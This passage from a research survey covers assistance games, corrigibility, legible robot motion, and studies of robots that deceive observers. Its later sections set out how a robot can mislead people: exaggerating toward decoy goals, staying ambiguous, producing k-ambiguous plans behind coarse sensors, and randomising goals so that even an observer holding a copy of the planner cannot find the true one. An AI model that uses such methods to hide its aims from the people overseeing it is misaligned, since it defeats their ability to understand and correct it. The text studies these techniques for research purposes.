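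A ceiling of this kind appears whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for some other goal. If k actions are best for the true goal and m for the other, R's belief in the true goal cannot rise above m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)). When the two goals have the same best actions, R learns nothing about which one is true.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible. They call a robot corrigible if H can steer it to any goal through ordinary actions, whatever the robot believed at the start. Whether the robot would accept being switched off is a separate question.

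### Two more levels of reasoning

Their remedy is a chain of four imagined players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- H0 works as if alone, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann model.
- R1 is a literal robot. It assumes that it is watching H0, updates its belief, and usually picks the best response but sometimes errs, with a β of its own.
- H2 knows how R1 will interpret and answer each of her actions, and chooses with that in mind.
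- R3 assumes that it is watching H2, updates its belief, and picks the best response. Only R3 acts in the real world.

In the block example, suppose the prior for the wide shape is 0.2, R1's β is 1, and H2 wants the tall shape. She can correctly place her block at the side or on top. After a side block, R1 still assigns the wide shape a probability of one third, and it spoils the tall shape 34% of the time. After a top block, R1 is sure of the tall shape and makes a mistake only 12% of the time. H2 therefore prefers to put her block on top. If she wants the wide shape, she puts it at the side, because a block on top would be wrong.

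R3 can now interpret a side block as a request for the wide shape, and how strongly it does so depends on how reliable it takes H to be. R3's belief in the wide shape reaches only 31% when H's β is 1, but it passes 50% at a β of about 2.7 and reaches 71% at 5 and 95% at 10. As β grows without limit, the belief approaches certainty, whatever R3 believed at the start.

The signal exists only because R1 makes mistakes. If R1 always chose the best response, both placements would lead to the tall shape, and an H2 who wanted it would have no reason to prefer one. With a β of 10 for R1, the difference between the placements shrinks to about 0.0025 points, and H's β would have to exceed 500 for R3's belief to pass one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat R1's β as a setting to choose, and use 1 for most of their calculations. So the meaning of a side block depends on errors that R3 will not make,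 and a real user is unlikely to work that out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the resulting convention is a focal point, since it comes from how a person would act alone. People may also find it natural to start with the part that only the tall shape has.

One round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair under two conditions. No action may be best for H2 under two different goals, and after H's signal the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if R had known θ from the start. A perfectly rational H2 then reveals the goal in one action, and the pair gets the highest total reward possible. Neither player could gain by changing policy, so there is no need to go on to H4 and R5. The Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response algorithm checks both conditions and returns a list of which actions signal which goals. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the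 number of actions for each player.

Both conditions are hard to meet. In the office supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an H with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 of reward on her own turn to send a better signal. If every goal needs its own action, H must have at least as many actions as there are goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games in which an action only narrows down the possible goals.

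Their results are calculations for the block example, with no human participants. With a prior of 1% for the wide shape, the literal robot's belief in that shape never exceeds 2% after one action, while R3's approaches certainty if H's β is high enough.

### Who pays for the mistake

The block example also obeys the ranking of Milli and Dragan. Suppose that 20% of people really do want the wide shape, that R knows this, and that everyone acts without mistakes. The average number of points is then:

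| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| H teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| H works as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Again, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of the people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that the two robots fail different people. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, whatever they do. The pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, but they could get it next time by starting on top.

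Much depends on whether people would discover this, which neither study tested. If they don't, making the robot steerable can cause many more errors. When 1% of people want the wide shape, a pragmatic robot that trusts the convention completely would build the wrong shape for about half of all the people who aren't teaching, while the literal robot would be wrong for one in a hundred. Steerability doesn't seem worth those errors in a robot that strangers use once, but it may be in one that the same person uses every day.

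### Learning from how people behave

A designer can also record people working with an assistant and train the robot to respond to whatever they do, without deciding in advance whether they teach. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in a Minecraft-like building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and searching ahead. AssistanceZero cannot see the goal, so it trains a neural network to predict the goal and H's next action, and uses those predictions in its search. The resulting robot policy is an approximate best response to one fixed model of H, which stands in for real people.

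The researchers built eight such models. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible. Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 games, half of them played with help from an experienced player. Another three combined imitation with planning to choose moves that were both useful and typical of people. The imitators predicted human moves best but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. After ten minutes, the imitator trained on all the recordings had finished 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people and 75% for the model that added planning to the same training.

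The researchers then used each model to train an assistant and tested each assistant with all eight models. The models with planning produced the best assistants and the efficient builders the worst. Here too, the model that predicted human moves most accurately was not the best training partner. The likely reason is that it could not finish a house, a limitation that has little to do with inferring goals.

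Most moves in the recordings also seem to have been ordinary building, even when people had a helper. An imitator trained only on people building alone predicted their moves with a helper almost as well as one trained on games with a helper (a cross-entropy of 2.15 against 2.06). But an average over thousands of moves could hide a few important ones, such as breaking a block to correct a mistake.

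In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human model's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. Two other assistants each built no more than 3% of the house. One predicted what the human would do next, as code completion tools do, and the other was a version of the first that the researchers trained further to copy the expert helper.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The researchers did not tell them which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how well it learned from their corrections.

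A pragmatic robot should behave this way, and the behaviour emerged without a formula for teaching. But the model of H stayed fixed throughout training, and each person played only one game with the assistant, so the study cannot show whether people would teach it differently once they knew how it reacted.

### Settling on a convention by repetition

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the long run, in which the pair play the same short game many times and H's goal may change between rounds. The assistant's policy works like a menu, with one response for each human action. If H knows the menu, she picks the entry that suits her current goal, such as pressing the blue button to get the blue object. Finding the best pair of policies therefore means finding the best menu. A new option helps less when the menu already has more good options, since H uses only one at a time. Efficient algorithms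 exist for problems with such diminishing returns, and they give the 1 − 1/e (63%) guarantee.

In their scheme, H runs a planner that uses the goals so far to choose a complete convention, consisting of a menu and her way of using it, and then plays her half. The assistant does not know which convention she has chosen. For each of her actions, it tracks which responses have earned the most reward, and it keeps experimenting in case the best response has changed. It never has to judge whether H is teaching, because it learns what an action means from the reward that follows.

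The pair can lose reward because H's planner chose a poor convention or because the assistant is still adapting to a new one. H should therefore change conventions rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% mark shrinks roughly as 1/T^¼. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new menu through a string of H's actions, it shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds would reduce the shortfall by a factor of 10 without the code and 100 with it.

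The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, but a real assistant would have to guess it from H's reaction. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play begins, so the guarantee does not cover someone whose wishes change in response to what the assistant did. The assistant can use any learning algorithm that adapts quickly enough, but H has to follow the planner's choices in every round, so the proof does not extend to people who adapt to a machine in their own way.

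## Legible motion and showing the goal early

In the previous section, H sent signals and R interpreted them. When R moves, H does the interpreting, watching its arm and guessing which object it is heading for. Dragan and colleagues modeled this guess mathematically in 2013. Their model explains why the motion people expect may tell them little about where a robot is going.

### The observer's inference

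The model is based on the principle of rational action from psychology, that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length. An observer who knows the goal expects each path with probability proportional to exp(−C), so the lowest-cost path is the most predictable.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason from the path back to the goal. Suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q, and let V_G(Q) be the cheapest cost of getting from Q to a goal G. Then

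P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)).

The exponent is minus the extra cost of the path if G is the goal. That extra cost is the cost so far plus the lowest cost of finishing at G, minus the cost of going directly from the start to G. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to whole paths.

Take two objects, A and B, each 10 units from the start and about 7 from each other, and let cost be distance. The robot is going to A, and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely. About halfway along, she is in this position:

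| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 5 | 5.5 |
| Cheapest remaining cost to A | 5 | 5 |
| Cheapest remaining cost to B | 7 | 8 |
| Detour if the robot is going to A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detour if the robot is going to B | 2 | 3.5 |
| Her belief in A | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The exaggerated path bends away from B, which raises its total cost from 10 to 10.5 but lowers the observer's remaining doubt at the halfway point from 12% to 5%.

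The legibility score is the average probability she gives to the true goal along the path, weighted toward the early part. The usual weight at time t is T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. If we check her belief a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. On the direct path she gives A probabilities of 0.68, 0.88 and 0.98, for a score of 0.80. On the exaggerated path she gives it about 0.84, 0.95 and 0.99, for a score of 0.90. Three quarters of the improvement comes from the first checkpoint, before the direct path has given her much evidence.

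This observer, like the one in Ho and colleagues' model, does not suspect that anyone is teaching, and the robot takes this into account when choosing its path.

### How far a path may stray

The planner in Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it in the direction that raises this score. They found that with two goals, this direction always points away from the other object and the score keeps rising however far out the path goes, so without a limit the planner would produce increasingly extreme motion.

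This is because the cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out of the formula and only the remaining costs affect the comparison. Suppose the arm swings out wide and has already travelled 11 units, with 5 still to go to A and 11 to B. Under the formula, the observer is 99.8% sure of A, although the robot has already travelled further than a complete direct trip.

A real person might decide that the robot had broken down. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives a breakdown a prior probability of 5% and thinks a broken robot is as likely to take any given path as a working one is to take a detour of 3 units. After the wild swing, she would assign 32% to A and 68% to a breakdown. After the gentle exaggeration in the table, she would still assign 94% to A and 1% to a breakdown.

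Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to let the planner raise the legibility score only while the path's total cost stays within a limit. They call the permitted region a trust region because they don't trust their model of the observer outside it. They acknowledge that the limit doesn't change the model itself.

To find where to set the limit, they made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two targets. One dot took the most predictable path, and the others had cost limits that doubled from 10 up to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept the data of 297. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it as soon as they felt sure of the target. Right answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored nothing.

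Every path with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly better than the predictable one. The average score peaked at 40 and then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at higher limits, but even at 320 the drop was not significant. Oddly, though, individual people at the high limits seemed either to guess almost at once or to wait until the end.

A follow-up with 90 people therefore showed only the first half of a path and asked them to name the target and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The path with a limit of 40 did better than both the predictable path and the one with a limit of 320, in correct answers as well as confidence. People who saw the wildest path were also significantly more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither target. (For the difference in confidence the paper prints p = 0.45, but its t-value of 2.43 suggests that 0.045 was meant.)

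These results are good evidence that some exaggeration helps and that too much confuses people. The figure of 40 comes from one scene with a dot in it, so a designer with a different robot or table would have to find the limit again. Dragan and Srinivasa also generated legible motion for an arm with seven joints, but they warn that nobody knows which paths people expect from such an arm. Their earlier work suggested that people disagree even about which robot motions are efficient.

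They raise the possibility of teaching users what to expect instead. But a person who has watched an arm swing wide a hundred times expects the swing, so if the arm then went straight for an object, she might take this as a sign of doubt or of a third object in between. The main study could not detect this effect because each person watched only one motion.

### Crowded tables and different viewpoints

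Exaggerating a motion makes the goal clearer only if the robot can move away from the other possible goals. With three objects in a row, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path. Suppose that halfway there the arm has 5 units left to the middle object and 6 to each neighbour. The observer then gives the middle object a probability of 58%. If the arm swerves left by one unit, the remaining costs are about 5.2 to the middle, 5.4 to the left and 6.9 to the right, and her belief in the middle object drops to about half. No motion can do much better than the direct one, so R would have to tell her its goal some other way.

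Objects that stand closer together also require more exaggeration. When an obstacle is on the side the arm would swing towards, the planner moves the arm closer to the obstacle to show where the arm is going, which conflicts with people's expectation that a robot will keep well clear of obstacles.

The score may also fail to match what people see. Researchers usually test a new measure of legibility by generating its best path and comparing that with a rival's. Comparing every pair of ten measures this way would take 45 experiments, as Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) point out in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They instead filmed a robot arm following eight hand-designed paths. Each of 640 participants watched one path in clips that stopped after a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of it, and guessed after each clip which of three objects the arm would pick up.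 The researchers could then check any measure against the share of people who guessed correctly, without running a new experiment.

Most of the ten measures had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with the human guesses. One did much better, but it uses people's guesses as an input, so it takes as much work as asking them. The measures designed for reinforcement learning all had negative correlations. They subtract points for longer paths, but the longer clips were easier to guess from.

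That confound may have made the other measures look better than they are. People become surer of the goal as they see more of the motion, so any formula whose value rises as the arm nears its goal will agree with them to some extent. The researchers also used the settings from the original papers without tuning them, which puts some measures at a disadvantage. Even so, the planner described in the previous pages optimizes a score that matches human guesses only roughly.

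In a second experiment, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated motions from one of three camera angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly. Eight of the ten measures ignore the viewer, so they gave all three angles the same score, and the original legibility score put the two motions in the wrong order. Two motions are too few to rank the measures, but the effect of the angle is to be expected, because a swing to the right that is obvious from the front can look from the side like an arm that has moved a little further away.

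If R knows where one person is standing, it can plan for what she sees. One of the ten measures projects the path onto her view before scoring it. When people stand on different sides of the table, the best path for one may be ambiguous for another, and R has to favour one of them or compromise.

A designer can also learn the observer model from data. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, train a neural network to score each point on a path by how strongly it suggests each goal. The program sums the scores along the path and converts the totals into probabilities, and training adjusts the network until these match labels such as the share of people who guessed each goal. The network worked with new positions and numbers of objects, and it needed less data than an alternative based on inverse reinforcement learning. But the labels in these tests came from four existing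 formulas, so the experiments show that the network can imitate such formulas. It could outperform them only if people supplied the labels.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made legibility adjustable in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. They generated many curved paths to each object and ranked them by a score like the one above, but based on how close each point is to the intended object relative to the other objects. They converted the ranks into labels from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learned to draw a path for a requested label, and a second diffusion model turned the path into arm movements.

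In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the system always reached its target. With its legibility setting at 1, it matched an earlier system built only for maximum legibility. For one of the blocks on a flat surface, the two systems scored 1.96 and 1.97 on a measure of distance from the other block, while a system that ignored legibility scored 1.54. Lowering the setting made the motion steadily more ambiguous, so it could also be used to hide a goal.

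The setting 0 labels the path in the middle of the ranking. Shi and colleagues describe it as the most predictable setting, but nothing in the method makes that path the one people expect. The study had no human participants, so it shows control over a formula but not how much control this gives over what an observer believes.

### Working alongside a legible robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had people do a physical task with a robot whose motion was functional (planned only to reach the goal without a collision), predictable, or legible. Legible motion made collaboration more fluent than predictable motion did. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the work less efficient and lowered people's opinion of the collaboration. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible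 motion also raised measures such as trust and comfort.

The example with A and B shows how an exaggerated path might help. Suppose H will take whichever object the robot leaves, and won't reach until she is 95% sure which one that is. On the direct path she waits until the arm has travelled about 6.3 units, and on the exaggerated path only 5.5. The exaggerated path therefore lets her start 0.8 units earlier but makes the robot arrive 0.5 units later. Whether the pair gains depends on whose time counts for more and on which of them finishes last. If nobody is waiting for the information, the detour only delays the robot.

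R could also say where it is going. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared motion with other signals in an online study with 210 people. Each person watched ten of 78 short videos in which a four-legged robot was about to turn, pass a pedestrian, start moving or deal with a crossing. The robot either gave no signal or signalled by leaning, crouching, gesturing with its arm, or using lights, speech or written text. Some videos combined signals that agreed or conflicted. Participants picked the robot's next action from six options and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

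| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Speech and text did best, and adding a second, matching signal did not make predictions more accurate. The comparison favours words because the text stated the answer ("TURNING LEFT"), the sign was enlarged and in plain view, and the videos had no street noise. Cohen and colleagues also hadn't optimised the body motion for legibility, so a planner like Dragan and Srinivasa's could exceed their 44%. Motion needs no shared language, though, and a person already watching the arm doesn't have to look elsewhere.

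The confidence ratings are more worrying than the accuracy. Without any signal, people rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 while doing slightly worse than random guessing among the six options. With body motion they were right three times as often, but their confidence fell to about 4.2. So people may be more confident when they are less accurate, and someone who acts only when she feels sure would act at the wrong times. Differences in trust between the signals were not statistically significant.

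### From one motion to a whole objective

To predict what the robot will do with a different set of objects, H needs to know what it optimises, not just which bottle its arm is reaching for. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) treats communicating this objective as inverse reinforcement learning with the roles swapped. H infers the robot's objective from its behaviour, and the robot chooses which examples to show her.

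The choice of situation matters because most behaviour reveals little about the objective. On an empty road, a self-driving car that cares mostly about speed drives the same way as one that cares mostly about keeping its distance. A person who starts out thinking the two objectives equally likely will still think so however long she watches. But if a car that cares about speed overtakes a slow lorry 90% of the time and a cautious one does so 20% of the time, seeing the car overtake once raises her belief that it cares mostly about speed to 82%. This method looks for situations in which an ordinary path reveals the objective, whereas a legible planner would change the path itself.

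Huang and colleagues mainly argue that people don't carry out this inference exactly. They proposed several models of approximate inference, used each to select examples of driving, and tested how well people could then anticipate the car's behavior in new situations. Examples chosen with some of the models helped people more. They concluded that how people extrapolate from examples needs further study. This is a serious gap, because the purpose of the examples is to help people extrapolate.

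In an assistance game, such examples would show H what R has concluded about θ. Before leaving a household robot alone for a week, she would learn more from seeing it deal with a half-empty bottle on the counter than from seeing it carry clean plates to an empty cupboard. If it throws away a bottle she wanted to keep, she can correct its belief at once.

### Showing a belief about someone else's goal

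*Legible Shared Autonomy* comes closest to this setting. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm, typically with a joystick, while the robot infers which object she wants and helps her reach it. This is meant for people with motor impairments, who benefit from leaving as much of the steering as possible to the robot. But if two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the most efficient help looks the same for both, so the user can't tell which one the robot has inferred. She keeps steering even if the robot is right, and finds out late if it is wrong.

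In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot reveals its guess about the person's goal through how it helps. R updates b from her joystick movements with the Boltzmann model and takes the most probable goal, θ*. It then rates each possible movement by the logarithm of a ratio: how likely a person would be to make that movement if she wanted θ*, divided by how likely she would be to make it if she wanted the goal most easily confused with θ*. R chooses the movement that maximises λ times the rating minus the distance that would remain to θ*.

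If a straight movement is equally likely for either object, its rating is 0. If a movement angled away from the other object is three times as likely for θ*, its rating is 1.1. With λ = 1, R will accept the angled movement even if it leaves R up to 1.1 units further from θ* than the straight one would. This is quick enough to compute at every step, while the older planner works out a whole path in advance and can't react when the user changes direction.

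The λ term rewards R for showing H what it believes, a reward that the equations of Fisac and colleagues leave out. λ is fixed, though, so R gives clarity the same weight whether or not H is still in doubt.

Liu and colleagues first ran a simulation in which 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that were close together and far from the start. They set λ to 0, 5 or 10, paused each trial halfway, and asked the participants whether the robot had understood and which target it had inferred.

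| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Rating for collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With ordinary assistance, people correctly identified what the robot had inferred only slightly more than half the time. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 made the motion feel more intuitive but didn't improve the collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

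Fifteen people then used a real arm with six joints to reach one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with ordinary assistance and five times with legible assistance (λ = 1). With legible assistance, they pushed the joystick 27% less and gave higher ratings, 8.3 instead of 5.1 for intuitiveness, but the task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. That is probably a good trade-off for someone who finds steering tiring. The evidence that people understood what the arm was doing comes from the simulation, because the researchers didn't stop the real arm to ask them.

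The motion shows θ* but not R's full belief b. An R that is 55% sure of the tissue box plans the same clear movement towards it as one that is 99% sure, and its doubt affects only how much control it takes. In the simulation, R supplied 40% of the combined motion when its confidence was at or below 60%. Halfway to the target and 90% confident, it supplied about 63%, and its share could rise to 80% close to the target. H would have to feel these differences through the joystick while steering. If she let go, R took over completely, whatever its confidence, and a movement based on a 55% guess would then look like one R was sure of.

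Neither study tested what happens when R is confident but wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that clear, forceful help could then make the mistaken belief more noticeable and harder to ignore. H can see the arm bend towards the wrong box while there is still time to object, but by then R may be supplying most of the motion. Her objections lower R's confidence and so return control to her, but the Boltzmann model limits how much R infers from each push on the joystick. If the boxes are close together, a push towards one is nearly as likely from someone who wants the other, so R will be slow to correct its belief.

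## Deceptive motion and what it does to observers

A robot that can predict what an observer will conclude from its motion can use the same formula to choose a motion that misleads her. In the example from the previous section, objects A and B are each 10 units from the start and about 7 from each other. Suppose the robot is going to A but first bends towards B. Halfway through the bend it has travelled 5.5 units, with 8 still to go to A and 5 to B. That is a detour of 3.5 units if its goal is A and 0.5 if its goal is B, so the observer gives A a probability of e^−3.5 / (e^−3.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.05, and wrongly gives B 0.95.

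Up to this point, the deceptive robot follows the path a legible robot would take to B. The legible trip takes 10.5 instead of 10, while the deceptive robot still has to cross over to A, which brings its total to 13.5. Dragan and colleagues note that with two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra effort deception takes.

The deception also has to end before the arm reaches its goal. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a radius around each goal within which that goal becomes the most likely. Here the radius is 3.5 units, because an arm within that distance of A must be closer to A than to B, whatever path it took. An observer who can see the whole motion therefore always gets some warning, though perhaps too little to act on.

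### Three strategies

To find out how people would mislead an observer, Dragan and colleagues asked six people and a senior animation designer to draw paths for a dot in eleven scenes with two or three possible goals. When asked for an ordinary path, all six drew a straight line, as the formula assumes. Their deceptive paths mostly followed one of three strategies, and the researchers then wrote an objective for each so that a planner could produce it:

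- **Exaggerating** means choosing a decoy and maximising the probability the observer gives it throughout the motion. In the scenes with two goals, 67% of the drawings did this.
- **Switching** means pointing to the decoy and the true goal in turn, for example by changing every quarter of the motion. This accounted for 14%.
- **Staying ambiguous** means keeping the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible until the end. This accounted for 5%.

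Another 7% went straight to the other object without exaggerating and then on to the real one.

In the example with A and B, an arm that travels 7 units up the middle has about 4.2 left to either object, so the whole trip is about 11.2 units, 1.2 longer than the direct path. The observer stays at 50% until the arm turns toward one of them. Making her confident in the wrong object takes an extra 3.5 units.

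The planner could not reproduce some of the drawings. Many people made the dot circle over the decoy as if hovering, and the animator lined the dot up with the decoy before moving it towards the decoy. The planner favours smooth paths, so it cannot produce such sharp turns. It also does not choose the timing, about which people disagreed. Most wanted the dot to dart to its goal at the end, but others thought that slow movement would make the robot look undecided.

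Six more people reached for real objects with their own arms, and three of them exaggerated their motion towards the decoy. A fourth moved to the decoy without exaggerating, and pointed out that an exaggerated reach would make an opponent in a game suspicious, a reaction the formula leaves out.

### How many people it fooled

Dragan and colleagues showed 234 people online one clip each of a dot heading for one of two objects. The dot took a straight path, the planner's exaggerated path, the animator's path or a typical hovering path from the amateurs, and the clip stopped early, midway or near the end. Participants named the object they thought the dot was heading for and rated their confidence. All three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight one. When the clip of the planner's path stopped near the end, 65% of viewers named the right object, but that figure is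 rough because each clip had only about 20 viewers. The planner's smooth turn revealed the goal sooner than the animator's did, and the amateurs' hovering path deceived people longest.

Another 313 people each saw a clip of one of the planner's three strategies. Exaggerating fooled the most people and switching the fewest. The formula had correctly predicted that exaggerating would work best, but it underestimated how effective both exaggerating and staying ambiguous would be. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were rightly unsure, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the dot was heading for one of the objects, although it was moving straight up the middle. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that people were confident when they had no signal to go on. An observer may therefore not notice that she lacks information the robot has withheld.

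The method also worked with a real seven-jointed arm, which 120 people judged from videos. Some explained that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle, which is almost exactly the reasoning in the formula. But when the arm turned towards its real target, some of them explained that away, for instance as the arm adjusting its angle before grasping the decoy. The formula's estimate would have changed with the remaining distances, but these people fitted the new evidence to what they already believed.

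People who repeatedly see the same deceptive strategy tend to become harder to fool, but a robot can keep them uncertain by mixing honest and misleading motion.

### Trick or accident

Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against the arm to see how people judge a robot that has misled them. The arm reached for one of two bottles, and the player tried to guess which one and take it first, scoring higher for being faster. After two practice rounds of predictable motion, the robot made one deceptive reach.

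Seven players thought the robot had misled them on purpose and five did not. Two of those five thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand. The other three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch. These three lost the round and also formed a false belief about how the arm works, which could mislead them the next time they watched it reach.

On average, players rated the robot as a better adversary and as more engaging after the trick, and trusted it less. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the adversary and trust ratings still differed significantly. Trust seemed to fall further among players who thought the trick was intentional, but the evidence is weak because one group had seven people and the other had five. One player who thought it was intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others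 agreed that it had broken no rules but said they now knew it could trick them.

Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, tested friendlier tricks on more people. Turkish ice cream vendors tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and whisking it away several times before handing it over. The researchers gave a robot arm a 55 cm rod with a cone held on by a magnet, and programmed five tricks, including bouncing the cone from side to side and swinging it away in a large arc just as the person reaches it. They recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each person received the cone once directly and once with tricks, in random order, and nobody had told them to expect teasing.

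The table shows which handover people rated higher. The effect size is partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings the type of handover accounts for. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

| Rating | Higher for | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Tricks | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Tricks | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Tricks | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Direct | 0.50 |
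| Robot's transparency | Direct | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Direct | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Direct | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Direct | 0.50 |
| Person's own competence | Direct | 0.62 |

The gain in the robot's competence rating is by far the weakest of these results. Kim and colleagues split people into groups that saw short, medium or long versions of the tricks, and the gain was not significant in any group. The length of the teasing made no significant difference to any rating. People who managed to take the cone during the tricks felt no safer than those who didn't, so the loss of perceived safety seems to come from how the robot behaved rather than from failing to get the cone.

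Some of the drop in trust ratings probably just describes accurately what the robot did. A robot that snatches a cone away several times has been unreliable at handing it over, and a person can rate it that way while still expecting it to be reliable with a cup of coffee. The ratings came from questionnaires after a single encounter, so they can't be used to tell whether the loss of trust would carry over to other tasks.

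In both experiments, researchers programmed the robot to mislead people in one short task, and the robot and person did not share a payoff. Players of the bottle game were the robot's opponents, and people taking the cone had no common task with it beyond the handover. The results show how people react to a trick they have just been through, but not whether a robot that gains only when H gains would ever choose to trick her, or how she would feel on learning that the trick had been for her benefit. Dragan and colleagues mention one possible use that involves a shared aim, in which a robot misleads physical therapy patients into exerting more force, but neither experiment resembles that case.

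### Hiding a goal behind coarse sensors

A robot may be able to hide its goal without moving oddly if the observer can't see its actions clearly. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats this as a planning problem called goal obfuscation. The observer knows the possible goals but not which one the robot has. She receives signals such as rough position readings, and several actions can produce the same signal. Her belief is the set of world states that fit the signals so far, without probabilities.

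A k-ambiguous plan reaches the true goal and leaves the observer with at least k possible goals at the end. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate it with a robot collecting a particular medical kit while an adversary tracks it through a coarse GPS sensor. The robot takes a four-step route whose GPS readings also fit a trip to a second kit, so k is 2. The same framework covers legible plans, in which the robot tries to leave as few possible goals as it can.

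Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish obfuscation, which keeps several goals plausible, from deception, which makes a decoy seem more likely than the true goal. In the motion studies, ambiguous motion corresponds to obfuscation and exaggerated motion to deception. The dot's goal had to become clear when it arrived, but the observer with the coarse GPS may never find out which kit the robot took.

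An adversary who has a copy of the planner can still find the robot's true goal by running the planner on each possible goal and seeing which one produces the signals she received. To prevent this, the robot draws a random set of k goals that includes its own, picks one of them at random and plans as if that were the true goal. It then looks for a plan that reaches its real goal while producing the same signals. If the goals are independent, even an adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true one. The exaggerating dot has no such protection, because an observer who knows that it always points at a decoy can pick the other object.

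A robot may also hide how it is pursuing a goal that the observer already knows. To do so, it must produce signals that fit several plans that differ from one another by at least a set amount. Sreedharan and colleagues developed this method for adversaries, but this version of deception comes closest to an assistance game. H knows θ, so R has no reason to hide it from her, but if she sees R's work only through a few status lights, many ways of pursuing θ will look the same to her.

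### A friend and an adversary in the same room

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) studies how a robot can fool an adversary without fooling a friendly observer when the two have different sensors. In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and factories A and B hold two each, so there are six possible pairs. The friendly observer can tell from barcodes which factory a package came from, and the adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows which pair it is carrying, while the adversary still has all six to choose from. If it loads one from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs.

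They score a plan by taking the number of goals the adversary still considers possible, subtracting the number the friend still considers possible, and dividing by one less than the total number of goals. The plan with both packages from A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, and the mixed load scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. Because the score depends only on the difference between the two counts, a plan that leaves the adversary with two goals and the friend with one scores 0.2, the same as a plan that leaves them with six and five, from which the friend learns almost nothing. A designer can rule out such plans by setting a minimum number of remaining goals for the adversary and a maximum for the friend. If both observers have the same sensors, no plan can leave them with different sets of possible goals.

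*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) returns to motion and the observer formula. Each observer sees only part of the floor and has a weight between −1 (adversary) and 1 (friend). The program looks for a path that is legible in the parts that friends see. The path can move towards a decoy while adversaries are watching or stay out of their sight. The table gives legibility scores for some of these paths, counting only what each observer sees.

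| Scene | Path | Friend | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views overlap in part (weights 1 and −1) | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
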